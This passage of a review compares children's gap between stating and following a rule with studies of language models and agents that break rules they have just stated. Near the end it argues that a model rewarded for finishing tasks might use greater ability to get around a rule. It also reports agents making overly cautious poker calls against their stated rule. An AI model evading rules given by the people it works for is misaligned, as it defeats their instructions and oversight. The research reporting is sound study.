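Only the .43 and the .37 were statistically significant. The other three tests correlated more strongly with one another, from .38 to .68. The researchers did not adjust these figures for age or verbal ability, either of which could make a child do better on every test. In Perner, Lang and Kloo's second experiment, such adjustments made a large difference to the link between card sorting and predicting someone's mistake. The correlations with card sorting here are therefore weak evidence for a shared ability.

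Van Bers and her coauthors also checked whether training in card sorting helped with the other three tests. Trained children did not improve significantly more than untrained ones on any of them, but this is weak evidence because the study compared only 18 trained children with 14 untrained ones, and most already scored close to the maximum at finding stickers. On grouping toys, the trained children gained 1.2 points out of 8 and the others 0.7, a difference that might have been significant in a larger study. It would also be surprising if feedback on six cards improved executive function in general.

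But longer programs have had much the same result. In *A Short Executive Function Training Program Improves Preschoolers’ Working Memory* (2015), Blakey and Carroll tested a four-session program with 54 four-year-olds. Trained children improved in working memory, including on tasks they had not practiced, but not in inhibition or flexibility. Van Bers and her coauthors cite meta-analyses by Sala and Gobet (2017) and by Kassai and coworkers (2019) in which training one executive skill did not improve the others. They also note that inhibition training has been even less successful, with children improving only on the tasks they practiced.

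A 2003 study by Kloo and Perner is an exception. Children trained in card sorting got better at a false-belief task, and children trained on false beliefs got better at card sorting, as the redescription account predicts. However, the card-sorting training combined feedback with explanations of how to redescribe the cards, so it is hard to tell which part helped.

The general lack of transfer could mean that there is no single ability to train. Children may acquire many separate skills, each tied to particular materials and purposes, much as Doebel argues. It could also mean that a general ability exists but depends mostly on maturation, and that training only teaches children ways to manage without it. Ramscar and his coworkers' account of three-year-olds is close to this second possibility.

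Buss and Spencer propose an experiment that could help answer this question. Children who fail the standard task would practice the easier version repeatedly, activating their frontal cortex each time, and researchers would see whether they then improve faster on the standard task. The dynamic field model predicts that they will, and that the benefits will extend beyond card sorting. If they improved only at card sorting, the improvement would look more like a skill learned for that task.

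## Does the gap close for good, or return on harder tasks?

A five-year-old who passes the card-sorting task may have closed the gap between stating a rule and following it, or may just find the task easy now. Results from older children suggest that the task has become easy, since many children of about six kept sorting by an earlier rule when Munakata and her coauthors had them play three games in a row instead of two.

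### Before the age of three

Zelazo and Reznick also found an earlier form of the gap with their rules about things that belong inside or outside a house. The 66 children in the first experiment of *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action* also had rules based on more natural categories, such as vehicles and musical instruments. At 31 and 33.5 months, children were better at naming the right category than at sorting by it, but 36-month-olds did equally well at both.

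On this task, the gap closes within about five months. But a child only has to know about snowmen to say that a snowman belongs outside, while to sort it, the child also has to remember which box is for outside things and choose it. The younger children may have known the category but had trouble remembering the rule. Help with remembering the rules made no difference to 32-month-olds, which counts against this explanation, but with only 12 children in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

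Children overcome another kind of inflexibility at about the same age. Zelazo and colleagues describe experiments by DeLoache in which children used a scale model of a room to find a toy hidden in the room itself. Two-and-a-half-year-olds often searched where they had last found the toy, whereas three-year-olds searched correctly. A three-year-old who no longer makes either mistake usually still fails to switch from color to shape.

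### Judging a speaker by tone of voice

Morton and Munakata used a speech task to find a gap in six-year-olds. The children heard a speaker whose words and tone of voice disagreed, as when someone reports good news in a sad voice. They were told to judge the speaker's feelings by the tone. They could state this rule, but they kept judging by the words.

As in card sorting, the usual question about the rule was easier than the task because the question contained no conflict. When Morton and Munakata tested knowledge and action under equal conflict, the gap between them disappeared. Children who misjudged the speaker also had trouble with questions in which the words and tone conflicted. So these six-year-olds, much like three-year-olds, fail when two rules conflict, but the evidence doesn't show that they fully know the rule and merely fail to act on it.

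This task is harder than card sorting, probably because children have spent years working out what people mean from their words. That habit must be much stronger than one formed by sorting six cards. On Munakata's account, a six-year-old may hold a new rule strongly enough to overcome the effects of a color game, but not strongly enough to ignore what a speaker is saying.

Children keep improving after six. *Does prefrontal connectivity during task switching help or hinder children's performance?* compared school-age children with adults on tasks that they did either separately or mixed. The children averaged 81% correct and the adults 96%. The children's accuracy fell more than the adults' when the tasks were mixed, and fell further on trials where the task had just changed.

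### Adults who switch correctly but slowly

Diamond and Kirkham (2005), in *Not Quite as Grown-Up as We Like to Think*, gave 49 undergraduates a computerized card-sorting task. A red truck and a blue star stayed at the bottom of the screen, and the students matched blue trucks and red stars to them by pressing one of two keys. The word "color" or "shape" appeared half a second before each picture and stayed on screen, so the students didn't have to remember the rule.

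The students were right 94% of the time, but they were much slower on the first two trials after the rule changed than on the last two before it (by 1.31 standard deviations). They also sorted faster by whichever dimension had come first, averaged over all 80 trials. Diamond and Kirkham conclude that the difficulty of switching "never completely disappears."

Both results have other possible explanations. By the end of the first game, the students had practiced its rule for eight trials, while the second rule was new to them. They might have been slower at the start of any new game, even one that didn't conflict with the last.

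The lasting advantage of the first dimension is also less certain than it looks. Halfway through, the students did a block of trials that mixed color and shape, which slowed them for some time afterward. This mixed block came after two of the three blocks for the first dimension but only one of the three for the second. The order of the blocks could therefore have produced part of the advantage, which was only just significant (p < .05).

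Even if adults find switching harder than it seems, they show no knowledge-action gap here, because they see the rule and follow it, if a little late. Diamond and Kirkham's view is that adults still have the child's attentional inertia but can overcome it. In support, they cite a study by Epley and coworkers on a different skill, working out what another person is referring to. Adults first assume that the speaker knows what they themselves know, even when they are aware that the speaker doesn't, and then correct themselves. Epley and coworkers suggest that people overcome this bias rather than outgrow it.

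If slowness were what remained of the child's difficulty, it should shrink as people get older. It doesn't always. *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence for increased cognitive flexibility in late childhood* measured how much longer 25 older children and 25 young adults took to respond when the task changed than when it stayed the same. The figures in that study depended on whether a cue indicated the task or participants had to remember it:

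| How participants knew which task to do | Extra time for children | Extra time for adults |
|---|---|---|
| From a cue | 71 ms | 53 ms |
| From memory | 74 ms | 133 ms |

When they relied on memory, the adults slowed significantly more than the children. The adults may have taken extra time to avoid mistakes. Diamond and Kirkham note that accuracy is usually the more sensitive measure in children and speed in adults, which makes it hard to compare the two groups on a single scale.

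### Patients who state the rule and break it

The most striking reports of adults who state a rule but don't follow it concern patients with frontal lobe damage. Luria described patients who were supposed to raise a hand when a light came on. They might say "I must raise my hand!" but not try to. Baddeley described a man with scissors and string who had been asked not to cut yet. He started cutting immediately, and when someone pointed out the mistake, he agreed that he wasn't supposed to cut the string but kept cutting.

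In *The central executive component of working memory*, Baddeley and Duncan retell both stories and acknowledge that, until their own experiments, researchers had reported such mismatches only as occasional and unpredictable events.

Luria, Pribram and Homskaya (1964), in *An Experimental Analysis of the Behavioral Disturbance Produced by a Left Frontal*, describe in much more detail one patient, a 43-year-old office worker with a large tumor. Asked to tap twice whenever the experimenter tapped once, she repeated the instruction correctly, tapped once, and said she had done it right. In another test, she had to make a fist when the experimenter raised a finger. At one point she said "I will raise my fist" while raising her finger.

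This is weak evidence about the frontal lobes in particular, because the whole left side of her brain was swollen. She also tired quickly, echoed questions, and gave wrong answers about her own family. Luria and colleagues acknowledge the wider damage but say they checked their results on other patients, including some with damage elsewhere in the brain.

It is also unclear whether she faced as much conflict in speaking as in acting. Seeing a raised finger tempts a person to copy the gesture, but not to say the wrong word. In a test that matched the two better, she had to say "left" and raise her left hand on hearing "one", and say "right" and raise her right hand on hearing "two". She had practiced the words without the movements eight times and made no mistakes, but in the test she sometimes said "right" and raised her left hand. This could reflect a gap between word and action, but the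 tumor had also weakened the right side of her body, which made her right hand harder to raise.

Milner's 1963 study of patients with frontal damage is the usual source for perseveration on the Wisconsin test. A 1991 study by Anderson and coworkers did not find that the test specifically identifies frontal damage. A patient who perseverates on the standard test may not know the new rule, since nobody has stated it.

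Stuss, Levine and colleagues (2000), in *Wisconsin Card Sorting Test performance in patients with focal frontal and posterior*, tested whether more information would help. They compared 35 patients with frontal damage, 11 with damage elsewhere and 16 healthy people. Everyone first sorted 128 cards in the usual way. The examiner then explained that the correct rule was always color, number or shape, and gave them 64 more cards. Only the patients did a last round of 64, in which the examiner also announced each change of rule without naming the new one.

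Most of the frontal patients did badly even after learning the three possible rules, and many had already named all three without help. When the examiner announced the rule changes, the worst-affected groups completed more than twice as many runs of ten correct cards as before, though practice may have contributed. They still tended to do worse than the other patients. Stuss and colleagues conclude that the main problem for most frontal patients is using the knowledge they have.

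That is better evidence than the bedside stories because it comes from a group with comparison patients. But a person who can list color, number and shape still has to work out which one applies now, while the three-year-old in the shape game has just been told. The results suggest a general difficulty in using information, but they don't show how often a patient knows the current rule and breaks it.

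The location of the frontal damage also matters. The ten patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes did not perseverate more than healthy people. Their problem was losing track after sorting several cards correctly, and it appeared after the examiner told them the three rules.

### Goal neglect

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues produced a similar mismatch in healthy adults. In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996), they call it goal neglect, which means disregarding part of a task despite having understood and remembered it. The person feels as though that part had slipped their mind.

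In the experiments that Baddeley and Duncan describe, pairs of letters or numbers flashed side by side, one pair every 0.4 seconds. Participants had to read out the letters on one side and ignore everything else. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign appeared briefly in the middle. A plus meant they should watch the right side from then on, and a minus meant the left.

Of 90 adults with an average age of 41, 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials. Almost all of them stayed on the side where they had started. Yet all 15 could explain what the sign meant, both before and after those trials, and pieces of paper marked PLUS and MINUS lay on the correct sides of the table as a reminder. When Baddeley and Duncan gave the same test to seven patients whose brain damage was mostly in the frontal lobes, five ignored the sign.

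Explaining the sign was easier than using it, since the participants had plenty of time to explain it but saw it for only a fifth of a second. Still, the speed of the task can't be the whole problem, because 7 of the 15 began to follow the sign after the experimenter asked everyone to repeat the rule and questioned half of them about the sign after every trial. In a later experiment, all 41 people, aged 60 to 70, eventually followed the sign once the experimenter pointed out their mistakes.

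The people who neglected the sign tended to have lower general intelligence. General intelligence, or Spearman's *g*, is psychologists' term for whatever makes people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Baddeley and Duncan measured it with the Culture Fair test, in which people solve unfamiliar puzzles about shapes and patterns.

| Participants | Correlation between ignoring the sign and errors on the Culture Fair test |
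|---|---|
| 90 adults aged 29 to 47 | .38 |
| 41 adults aged 60 to 70 | .54 |
| 38 adults aged 40 to 50, doing a second task at the same time | .56 |

In the first group, people who scored more than one standard deviation below average almost always ignored the sign, and nobody who scored more than one above average did. But there were few people at either extreme, and even a correlation of .56 leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. Among the older adults, vocabulary had almost no correlation with neglect (.05). Neglect seems to depend on the ability to deal with new problems rather than on knowledge of words.

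The number of instructions also seems to matter. In the third experiment, participants had the added task of pressing a key when a dot appeared. Early in the session, those who heard about the dots first missed an average of 3.2, and those who heard about them after the long instructions for the letters missed 6.6. Missing dots was much more strongly related to Culture Fair errors in the second group (.64, compared with .12). These groups were small, and Baddeley and Duncan say the result needs replication.

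Duncan (1995) proposes in *Attention, intelligence and the frontal lobes* that frontal damage and low general intelligence both affect how people select goals when a situation is new or gives them little prompting. This fits the letter task well but card sorting less well, because the three-year-old has only one new pair of rules to follow and hears it before every card, which is about as much prompting as an experimenter can give. Adults who neglected the sign also corrected themselves once someone pointed out their mistakes, whereas some three-year-olds keep sorting the old way after being told it is wrong.

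### What "disappears with development" can mean

The gap does close in the sense that children come to make fewer mistakes on a particular task. Nearly all children learn to sort inside things from outside things, and later to switch from sorting by color to sorting by shape.

The gap between stating a rule and following it returns on harder tasks. Six-year-olds show it when the rule involves tone of voice, and some healthy adults show it when the rule involves a plus sign. Zelazo and Frye's theory predicts that children will have trouble again whenever a task needs one more level of rules, and Munakata's account predicts trouble whenever an old habit is strong enough. The redescription account gives less reason to expect the gap to return, because a child who has understood that one thing can have two descriptions shouldn't have to learn this again at six.

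But these studies tested different people on different tasks, so a gap at 33 months and one at 40 years may be similar only on the surface. Researchers could learn more by following the same children from card sorting to the speech task, each time asking questions that involve as much conflict as the task itself. If one ability were responsible for both gaps, the children slowest to pass the first task should also be slowest to pass the second, even after allowing for age and verbal ability.

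Adults' slower responses after a rule change are the weakest evidence that the child's problem persists into adulthood. The delay may show that switching always takes effort, but these adults still follow the new rule, though a fraction of a second late.

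## Gaps between what language models state and what they do

A language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers, plans and computer code. Developers often train it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries different responses and the training makes higher-scoring ones more likely. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model can also serve as an agent, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines as something that acts, observes the effects and adapts to them.

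A chain of thought makes it easy to see when a language model states a rule and then breaks it. The child studies give a reason for caution in interpreting such cases, because many three-year-olds who seem to know a rule answer questions about it incorrectly when those questions involve as much conflict as the card they have to sort. When a language model breaks a rule it has stated, it therefore matters whether stating the rule was as hard as following it.

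### A model that works out the rule and then ignores it

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured such a gap in Gemma 2, a family of fairly small models that Google released in 2024. It used a bandit task, named after slot machines, in which the model chooses among several buttons. Each press gives a random reward around that button's fixed average. The model doesn't know the averages and has 50 presses to earn as much as it can. The best button so far is a safe choice, but an untried one might give more.

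The researchers told the model to follow a well-known method for this problem, the Upper Confidence Bound (UCB) rule. The rule gives each button a value and selects the button with the highest one:

UCB value = average reward so far + √(2 × ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of presses so far, and n is the number of presses of that button. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, which shrinks as that button is pressed more. For an untried button, n is zero, so its value counts as infinite and it is pressed first.

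In one example, the model had pressed blue 4 times and green 7 times, and had not tried the other buttons. With the averages that the model worked out, 0.49 and 0.92, the values should be:

- blue: 0.49 + √(2 × 2.40 / 4) ≈ 1.58
- green: 0.92 + √(2 × 2.40 / 7) ≈ 1.75
- each of the others: infinite

The model wrote 1.17 for blue and 1.47 for green, which were inaccurate but in the right order. It also correctly wrote that the other buttons had infinite values. Then it concluded that green had the highest value and pressed green.

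Schmied and colleagues ran the largest Gemma 2 model, with 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), through 64 of these games. They counted its reasoning as correct if it gave the highest value to the right button, even if the figures were off. The reasoning was correct 89% of the time according to an appendix, or 87% according to the main text. Yet when its reasoning was correct, the model made the optimal choice only 21% of the time. It made a greedy choice, meaning the button with the highest value among those already tried, 58% of the time, though the paper's introduction puts this share at 64%.

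By these definitions, the model made all its greedy mistakes while at least one button was still untried, because once it has tried every button, the best of the tried buttons is the best button. So this gap is a failure to try something new. To count as reasoning correctly on those steps, the model had to do little more than write "infinite" beside a button with no presses.

The tasks of stating and acting were more comparable here than in the usual test of three-year-olds, because the model did both in a single response, with the same history and its own calculations available. They still differed somewhat, because the model calculates for one button at a time but has to choose between an unknown button and one that has been giving good rewards.

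### What reinforcement learning changed

Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on their own chains of thought. The training rewarded any reasoning that led to high-reward buttons. Afterward, both models lost less reward from pressing inferior buttons, and the smaller one tried 12% more of the buttons. In tic-tac-toe, where a win counts 1 and a loss −1, separate training raised the smaller model's average score against a random opponent from 0.15 to 0.75.

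The smaller model had also shown a habit that looks like perseveration. When one button appeared repeatedly in the history, the model tended to press it again, even if another had given higher rewards. With many repetitions it did so 96% of the time, compared with 14% for the largest model. The model hadn't formed the habit by acting, because a random program had made the first presses in these histories and the researchers had then repeated the last one. In that respect it resembles the children who perseverated after only watching an adult sort. Training reduced the habit from 70% to 35% of choices when there were few repetitions, but the habit stayed strong when there were many.

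Two other results suggest that the main problem was too little exploration. Giving the models an extra point during training each time they tried a new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%. When the models had to try every button once at the start, the largest one did almost as well as the UCB rule, without any training.

Schmied and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning narrows the gap between knowing and doing. That is plausible, but they measured the mismatch between reasoning and choice only in the largest model, which they didn't train. The trained models explored more and received more reward, which doesn't show whether they also followed their own reasoning more often.

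### Poker agents that break the rule they have just restated

In the example with the green button, the model drew the wrong conclusion from its own numbers and acted on it, rather than deciding on an untried button and then pressing green. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026) separates the two steps, reaching a conclusion and acting on it, in agents playing Texas Hold'em poker.

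Each agent had to write its estimated chance of winning, the "pot odds" (the share of the pot it would have to pay to stay in), a rule, and a decision. The rule was to fold if the chance of winning was below the pot odds, to raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise to call. In one hand, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model from October 2025, wrote a 0.42 chance of winning and pot odds of 0.167, so the rule required a raise. It restated the rule correctly but then announced a call, citing the hand's "marginal strength."

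Claude Haiku's action differed from its announced decision only 0.7% of the time. A cruder method, which guessed the decision from phrases in the reasoning, had put the mismatch at 26%, mostly because the reasoning mentioned several possible moves before settling on one. The main gap was between the rule and the decision. In a third of the errors that Wang could interpret, the announced decision broke the rule the agent had just written. In all but one of these 218 cases, the decision was too cautious.

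Restating the rule was very easy because the prompt gave its exact wording and told the agent to write it out. The restatement is about as informative as a child repeating a rule heard a few seconds ago. But to apply the rule, the agent only had to compare two numbers it had also just written, so difficulty is unlikely to fully explain the violations. When Wang told the agent to apply the rule mechanically, violations fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions.

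That result suggests the agent partly treated the rule as advice. The original prompt was to play as an expert, and the rule is crude, so some of the calls may have been reasonable poker. DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length, broke the rule in only 3.1% of its decisions, compared with 11.3% for Claude Haiku in the same kind of test.

### Calling a source a liar and then believing it

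A model can also identify a dishonest source and then seem to trust it. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) tested this with two Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-70B, all from 2024. In each round of a game, one of two options pays a point, and a source reports the result. After the fourth round, the source may start to report the opposite of the result. The model also sees a verified record of one later round, which is enough to show whether the source is lying.

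Separate prompts then ask the model whether the source is lying and which of two new options pays. If the source lies, the option it reported as paying nothing is the one that pays. On histories where the Qwen models had correctly called the source a liar, they still followed its report 80% to 88% of the time. Llama did so 56% to 63% of the time.

The second question was harder than the first. The first required only comparing the record with the report. The second required the model to do that and then reverse another report, all without writing any reasoning, because it had to reply with a single letter. The model also couldn't see its answer to the first question.

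In Nik Khah's control, the prompt stated whether the source was lying, and the models answered the second question correctly about 99% of the time. They could therefore act on a verdict they were given, but they failed to reach the verdict and use it in one step without writing it down. This is a weakness, but a poor example of knowing something and acting against it. Some of the correct verdicts may also have reflected little knowledge, since the larger Qwen model called an honest source a liar in 38% of cases where nothing had changed.

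### The right treatment, mentioned but not chosen

The gap also appears in newer models, though less often. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026 on 2,005 decisions about cancer care. Each model sometimes mentioned the correct next step in its reasoning but gave a final answer that was not correct. The rate ranged from 3.1% of decisions for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 9.1% for Qwen 3.6-Plus.

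Mentioning the right step is much easier than choosing it. Typically, a model listed two or three treatments that the guidelines permitted, then asked for more information. Including the right treatment in a list doesn't show that the model knew which one was right. These percentages are therefore best read as an upper limit on how often a model knew the right step but didn't choose it.

A small gap isn't necessarily a good sign. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the smallest gap because it committed to an action more readily, often the wrong one. On the guideline questions, it acted when it should have stopped or confirmed something first in 20.9% of cases, compared with 4.2% to 7.7% for the seven more cautious models.

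### Reading knowledge from inside a model

Besides reading a model's answers, researchers can look for evidence of what it knows by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some fact about a case from the model's internal activity. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) did this with Qwen 2.5 7B and 400 patient cases, 144 of which involved a medical hazard. Given one hazardous and one harmless case, the probe would rank the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. The model's written answers flagged only 65 of the 144 hazards, or 45%.

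Basu and colleagues describe this as a 53-percentage-point gap between knowledge and behavior, but the two figures measure different things. The first measures the ranking of pairs of cases, while the second depends on whether the answer contained certain urgent words. The probe also learned from doctors' labels, which the model never saw.

Another problem is that the hazards and the harmless cases came largely from different sources. Of the 144 hazards, 132 came from vignettes written by a doctor, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases were real messages from patients. A probe that could only distinguish invented vignettes from real messages would therefore score about 83%. That can't explain all of the 98.2%, but it could explain a good part of what looks like medical knowledge.

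Even an accurate probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) reports that probes detected a planted arithmetic mistake almost perfectly in small Qwen and Llama models, but were close to chance at predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong. In the hazard study, shifting the model's internal activity toward the pattern of correctly flagged cases fixed only 19 of 79 missed hazards and made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. The model may have had the information but been unable to use it, or the researchers may have changed the wrong thing.

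### Card sorting with a hidden rule

A model might break a rule it can state because it loses track of the rule, because a stronger habit overrides it, or because its training rewarded something else. Psychologists' tests of executive function should help separate these causes, and several groups have given such tests to language models. Most used the Wisconsin test, and their results conflict. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025), every model did substantially worse than people, and perseverative errors didn't become rarer as a model spent longer with a new rule. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), all the models except DeepSeek did significantly better than people.

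We can learn little about the children's problem from either result, because the rule in the Wisconsin test stays hidden. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) notes that even the full conversation history doesn't contain the rule.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, came closer by adding an explicit instruction. Agents could do the same scheduling work with any of three groups of tools, but which group was reliable changed without warning. Some agents were also told to reuse whatever worked last and to switch groups after a failure. The score multiplies the shares of calls that went to the reliable group after each change, so a perfect score is 1.

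| Model | Score without the policy | Score with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

Without the policy, GPT-5.5 completed most of its tasks but scored low because it called unreliable tools alongside the reliable ones. The policy stopped this. The last two models barely improved, although the prompt told them what to do after a failure. They failed to follow the rule, but Ye didn't test whether they could state it, so the result doesn't show a gap between stating a rule and following it.

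### Rules that fade during a conversation

Some models seem to lose track of a rule as a conversation continues. In *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026), a user told GPT-5.4 never to recommend a product above $50, and eight turns later the model recommended headphones for $349. In *SEQUOR* (2026), models' accuracy in following even a single instruction fell by 26% over 50 turns. These failures resemble those of the adults who lose track of part of a task more than those of three-year-olds, who hear the rule before every card.

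Models in *SEQUOR* tended to recover their original accuracy when new instructions replaced the old ones, then declined again, so changing the rule doesn't seem to be the main difficulty for them. Children who perseverate, by contrast, fail as soon as the rule changes.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) also suggests, despite its title, that sticking to an old instruction does not fully explain models' errors. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points when a user proposed a change to a task and went ahead with it, and by 8.1 points when the user proposed a change and then decided against it. A model stuck on the old instruction should have done well in the second case, because that instruction still applied. A harmless clarification lowered accuracy by 4.4 points, so most of the first drop was not due to the change itself.

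### Old meanings that override new instructions

The evidence for habit is better in versions of the Stroop test, the color-word test from the research on negative priming. In the text version used in *CogBattery* (2026), people's accuracy fell from 98% when the word and the color agreed to 93% when they conflicted, while the models' fell from 93% to 56%. On conflicting items, the models answered with the word itself 38% of the time, compared with 4% for people. The difference was smaller in larger models.

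Some of this interference may come from the wording of the question. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) asked models that process images, "What color is the word in this image?" This could mean the color of the ink or the color the word names, so a model that answers with the word may have interpreted the question the second way. More specific wording changed the size of the effect but didn't remove it.

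*Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) tested habit more directly by giving familiar words new meanings. Across 11 models, the more strongly a model favored a word's usual meaning, the more that meaning interfered with the new one. A fading instruction alone wouldn't produce this pattern, but Munakata's account would predict it, with the habit coming from years of ordinary text rather than from sorting five or six cards.

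### The closest match to the children's task

None of these tests combines an announced rule change with a separate check of what the model knows. *StateWise* (2026) comes closest. In its conversations, the model is given rules for its replies, such as using no commas or writing an exact number of sentences, and is later told that some of them no longer apply. Before any special training, the model went back to following withdrawn rules at a rate of 9% to 13% on every turn after the change, and the rate didn't decline as the conversation went on.

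*StateWise* also measured separately how well the model tracked which rules were in force. One form of training made the model better at following active rules but also made it relapse more often into withdrawn ones. A later training stage removed most of these relapses without making the model's record of the rules more accurate. *StateWise* concludes that "tracking and obeying are separable skills."

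Listing the current rules and writing a reply that follows them all may not be equally hard. But the comparison before and after training avoids much of this problem, because the record stayed the same while the behavior changed. The model evidently had the information it needed, but its earlier training had done little to make it use that information.

The parallel with children is still loose. A three-year-old who perseverates gets nearly every card wrong, whereas the model went back to the withdrawn rule about one time in ten. Withdrawing a rule also doesn't create a conflict like the one between sorting by color and sorting by shape. Once a user lifts a ban on commas, a reply without commas breaks no rule, and a short reply may have none by chance.

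Training may explain some of the other gaps too. A model whose training favored cautious answers may override a poker rule that calls for a raise, or ask for more information after naming the right treatment. Neither Wang nor Zhang and colleagues tested this by retraining a model. The bandit task provides more direct evidence, because adding a point for untried buttons changed how much the model explored. This shows that a different reward can reduce this kind of failure, but not that the original training caused it.

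## Would more reasoning capacity close such gaps in AI?

Most children stop making the card-sorting error by the age of five. Language models may also outgrow such gaps as their reasoning improves, but this could depend on how it improves. Developers can make a model larger, let it write a longer chain of thought, or train it on problems with rewards for correct reasoning. New models often combine all three, and when researchers change only one, the results don't always agree.

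### What the accounts of children predict

Psychologists developed their accounts of card sorting to explain children, so the predictions in this table are inferences from those accounts.

| Why children fail | A similar fault in a language model | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| They have not related one pair of rules to the other | The model can state a rule but doesn't compare it with the case at hand | Reasoning that brings the rule and the case together |
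| Their attention stays on the old feature | A strong habit from training overrides the instruction | Training that weakens the habit, since extra reasoning may leave it in place |
| They hold the new rule too weakly | The instruction loses influence as the model writes more | Repeating the rule just before the model acts |
| They have not linked words such as "shape" strongly enough to features | The model hasn't learned what the rule applies to | Practice with that particular content |

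Only the first row gives a clear reason to expect more reasoning to help. If the third row is right, a long chain of thought could do harm, because it puts more text between the instruction and the answer. The predictions also overlap. For example, repeating a rule just before the model acts gives it another chance to compare the rule with the case.

### The case for yes and the case for no

Many of these failures look like mistakes in reasoning, which is the best argument that more capacity would fix them. In the bandit task, for example, Gemma 2 drew the wrong conclusion from values it had just written down. A better reasoner should make that mistake less often, and it could check its answer against the instruction before giving it. Goal neglect is also rarer in people who score higher on tests of general intelligence, though that is weak evidence about models.

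The best argument that more reasoning capacity would not close such gaps is that a model can reason well and still break a rule if its training has given another goal more weight. A model that was rewarded for finishing tasks might use greater ability to find a way around the rule. Longer reasoning also adds more of the model's own text to its context, which may leave less attention for the instruction.

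Both arguments could be right about different failures. More capacity might remove the careless mistakes and leave the rest.

### Larger and smaller models

*Say One Thing, Do Another?* (2025) has some of the clearest evidence that more capacity would help close such gaps. It tested agents that operate a phone by looking at the screen, reasoning about what to do and then acting. The mismatch between reasoning and action shrank steadily as the models got larger, though it was still over 10% in models with 72 billion parameters.

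In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), larger Qwen 3 models changed their answers less often when a question was reworded. Reasoning also helped, but neither size nor reasoning eliminated the problem. Answering reworded questions consistently isn't the same as following a rule, but a model that is sensitive to wording may well give one answer when asked about a rule and another when it has to apply the rule.

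The results are less regular for instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, added instructions such as "use no commas" to 420 math problems and checked the answers with a program. The Qwen3 family did as follows:

| Parameters | Followed every instruction | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 27.9% | 32.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 30.2% | 51.2% |
| 4 billion | 44.1% | 58.6% |
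| 8 billion | 37.9% | 66.4% |
| 14 billion | 50.7% | 64.3% |
| 32 billion | 43.8% | 70.0% |

Larger models generally did better on both, but the largest followed instructions only about as well as a model one-eighth its size. Fu and colleagues did not test whether the models could state the instructions they broke, though the instructions were simple and stayed in the prompt.

A larger model can also have a larger gap. In *DecoyCount*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models count things in pictures that suggest a wrong number, such as six bottles in a package printed with "24." The models did this with and without a cue, such as an instruction to ignore printed numbers. The gap is the accuracy they gained from the cue. In the Qwen3.5 family, it grew from about 9 percentage points in the model with 4 billion parameters to about 13 in the one with 27 billion.

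This doesn't show that larger models are worse at using what they can do. The smaller model counted too poorly, even with the cue, to have a large gap. Removing the cue left the smaller model with 61% of its correct answers and the larger model with 59%, so by this measure size made almost no difference. The researchers also kept only pictures that three earlier models had miscounted without a cue, which probably makes the gaps look bigger than they would be on ordinary pictures.

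### Reasoning switched on and off

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, measured what reasoning does to a gap of this kind. A model called gpt-oss-20b moved around a small grid with walls, a key and a locked door. The researchers used the model's internal activity to estimate where it took itself to be, and its choices to estimate how much it valued each position. They then calculated:

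belief-action gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the move chosen

The gap fell substantially, from an average of 0.467 when the model had to move immediately to 0.268 after it reasoned. But the estimates are rough. Before reasoning, the estimated values predicted only 29% of the model's moves, compared with 25% for random guessing among four directions.

Okcu and colleagues also describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a direction was blocked and still moved that way. The reports came from separate prompts, so they have the same weakness as simple knowledge questions. In another analysis, the model typically settled on its preferred move about halfway through its reasoning, so adding more reasoning may achieve little.

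Reasoning can make models worse at following simple instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models instructions such as "write at least 400 words", and 13 followed them less well when told to reason step by step. The table shows the share of instructions that four of the models followed. In the last column, the models also reviewed their reasoning and answer before finishing.

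| Model | No reasoning | Reasoning | Reasoning and review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 92.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 85.6% | 77.3% | 84.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 57.7% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0% | 40.7% | 34.9% |

Reasoning helped with some requirements, such as using a rare letter six times. It hurt when a model focused on content and missed a word limit, or added a helpful comment that broke a rule. The review step directs reasoning at the rule, and it helped most of the more capable models, which supports the first prediction. But on a second test with more complicated instructions, the step lowered most models' scores.

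Li and colleagues also found that models gave less attention to the words of the instruction while answering if they had reasoned first. This fits the idea that the instruction loses influence, though the drop in attention may not have caused the mistakes.

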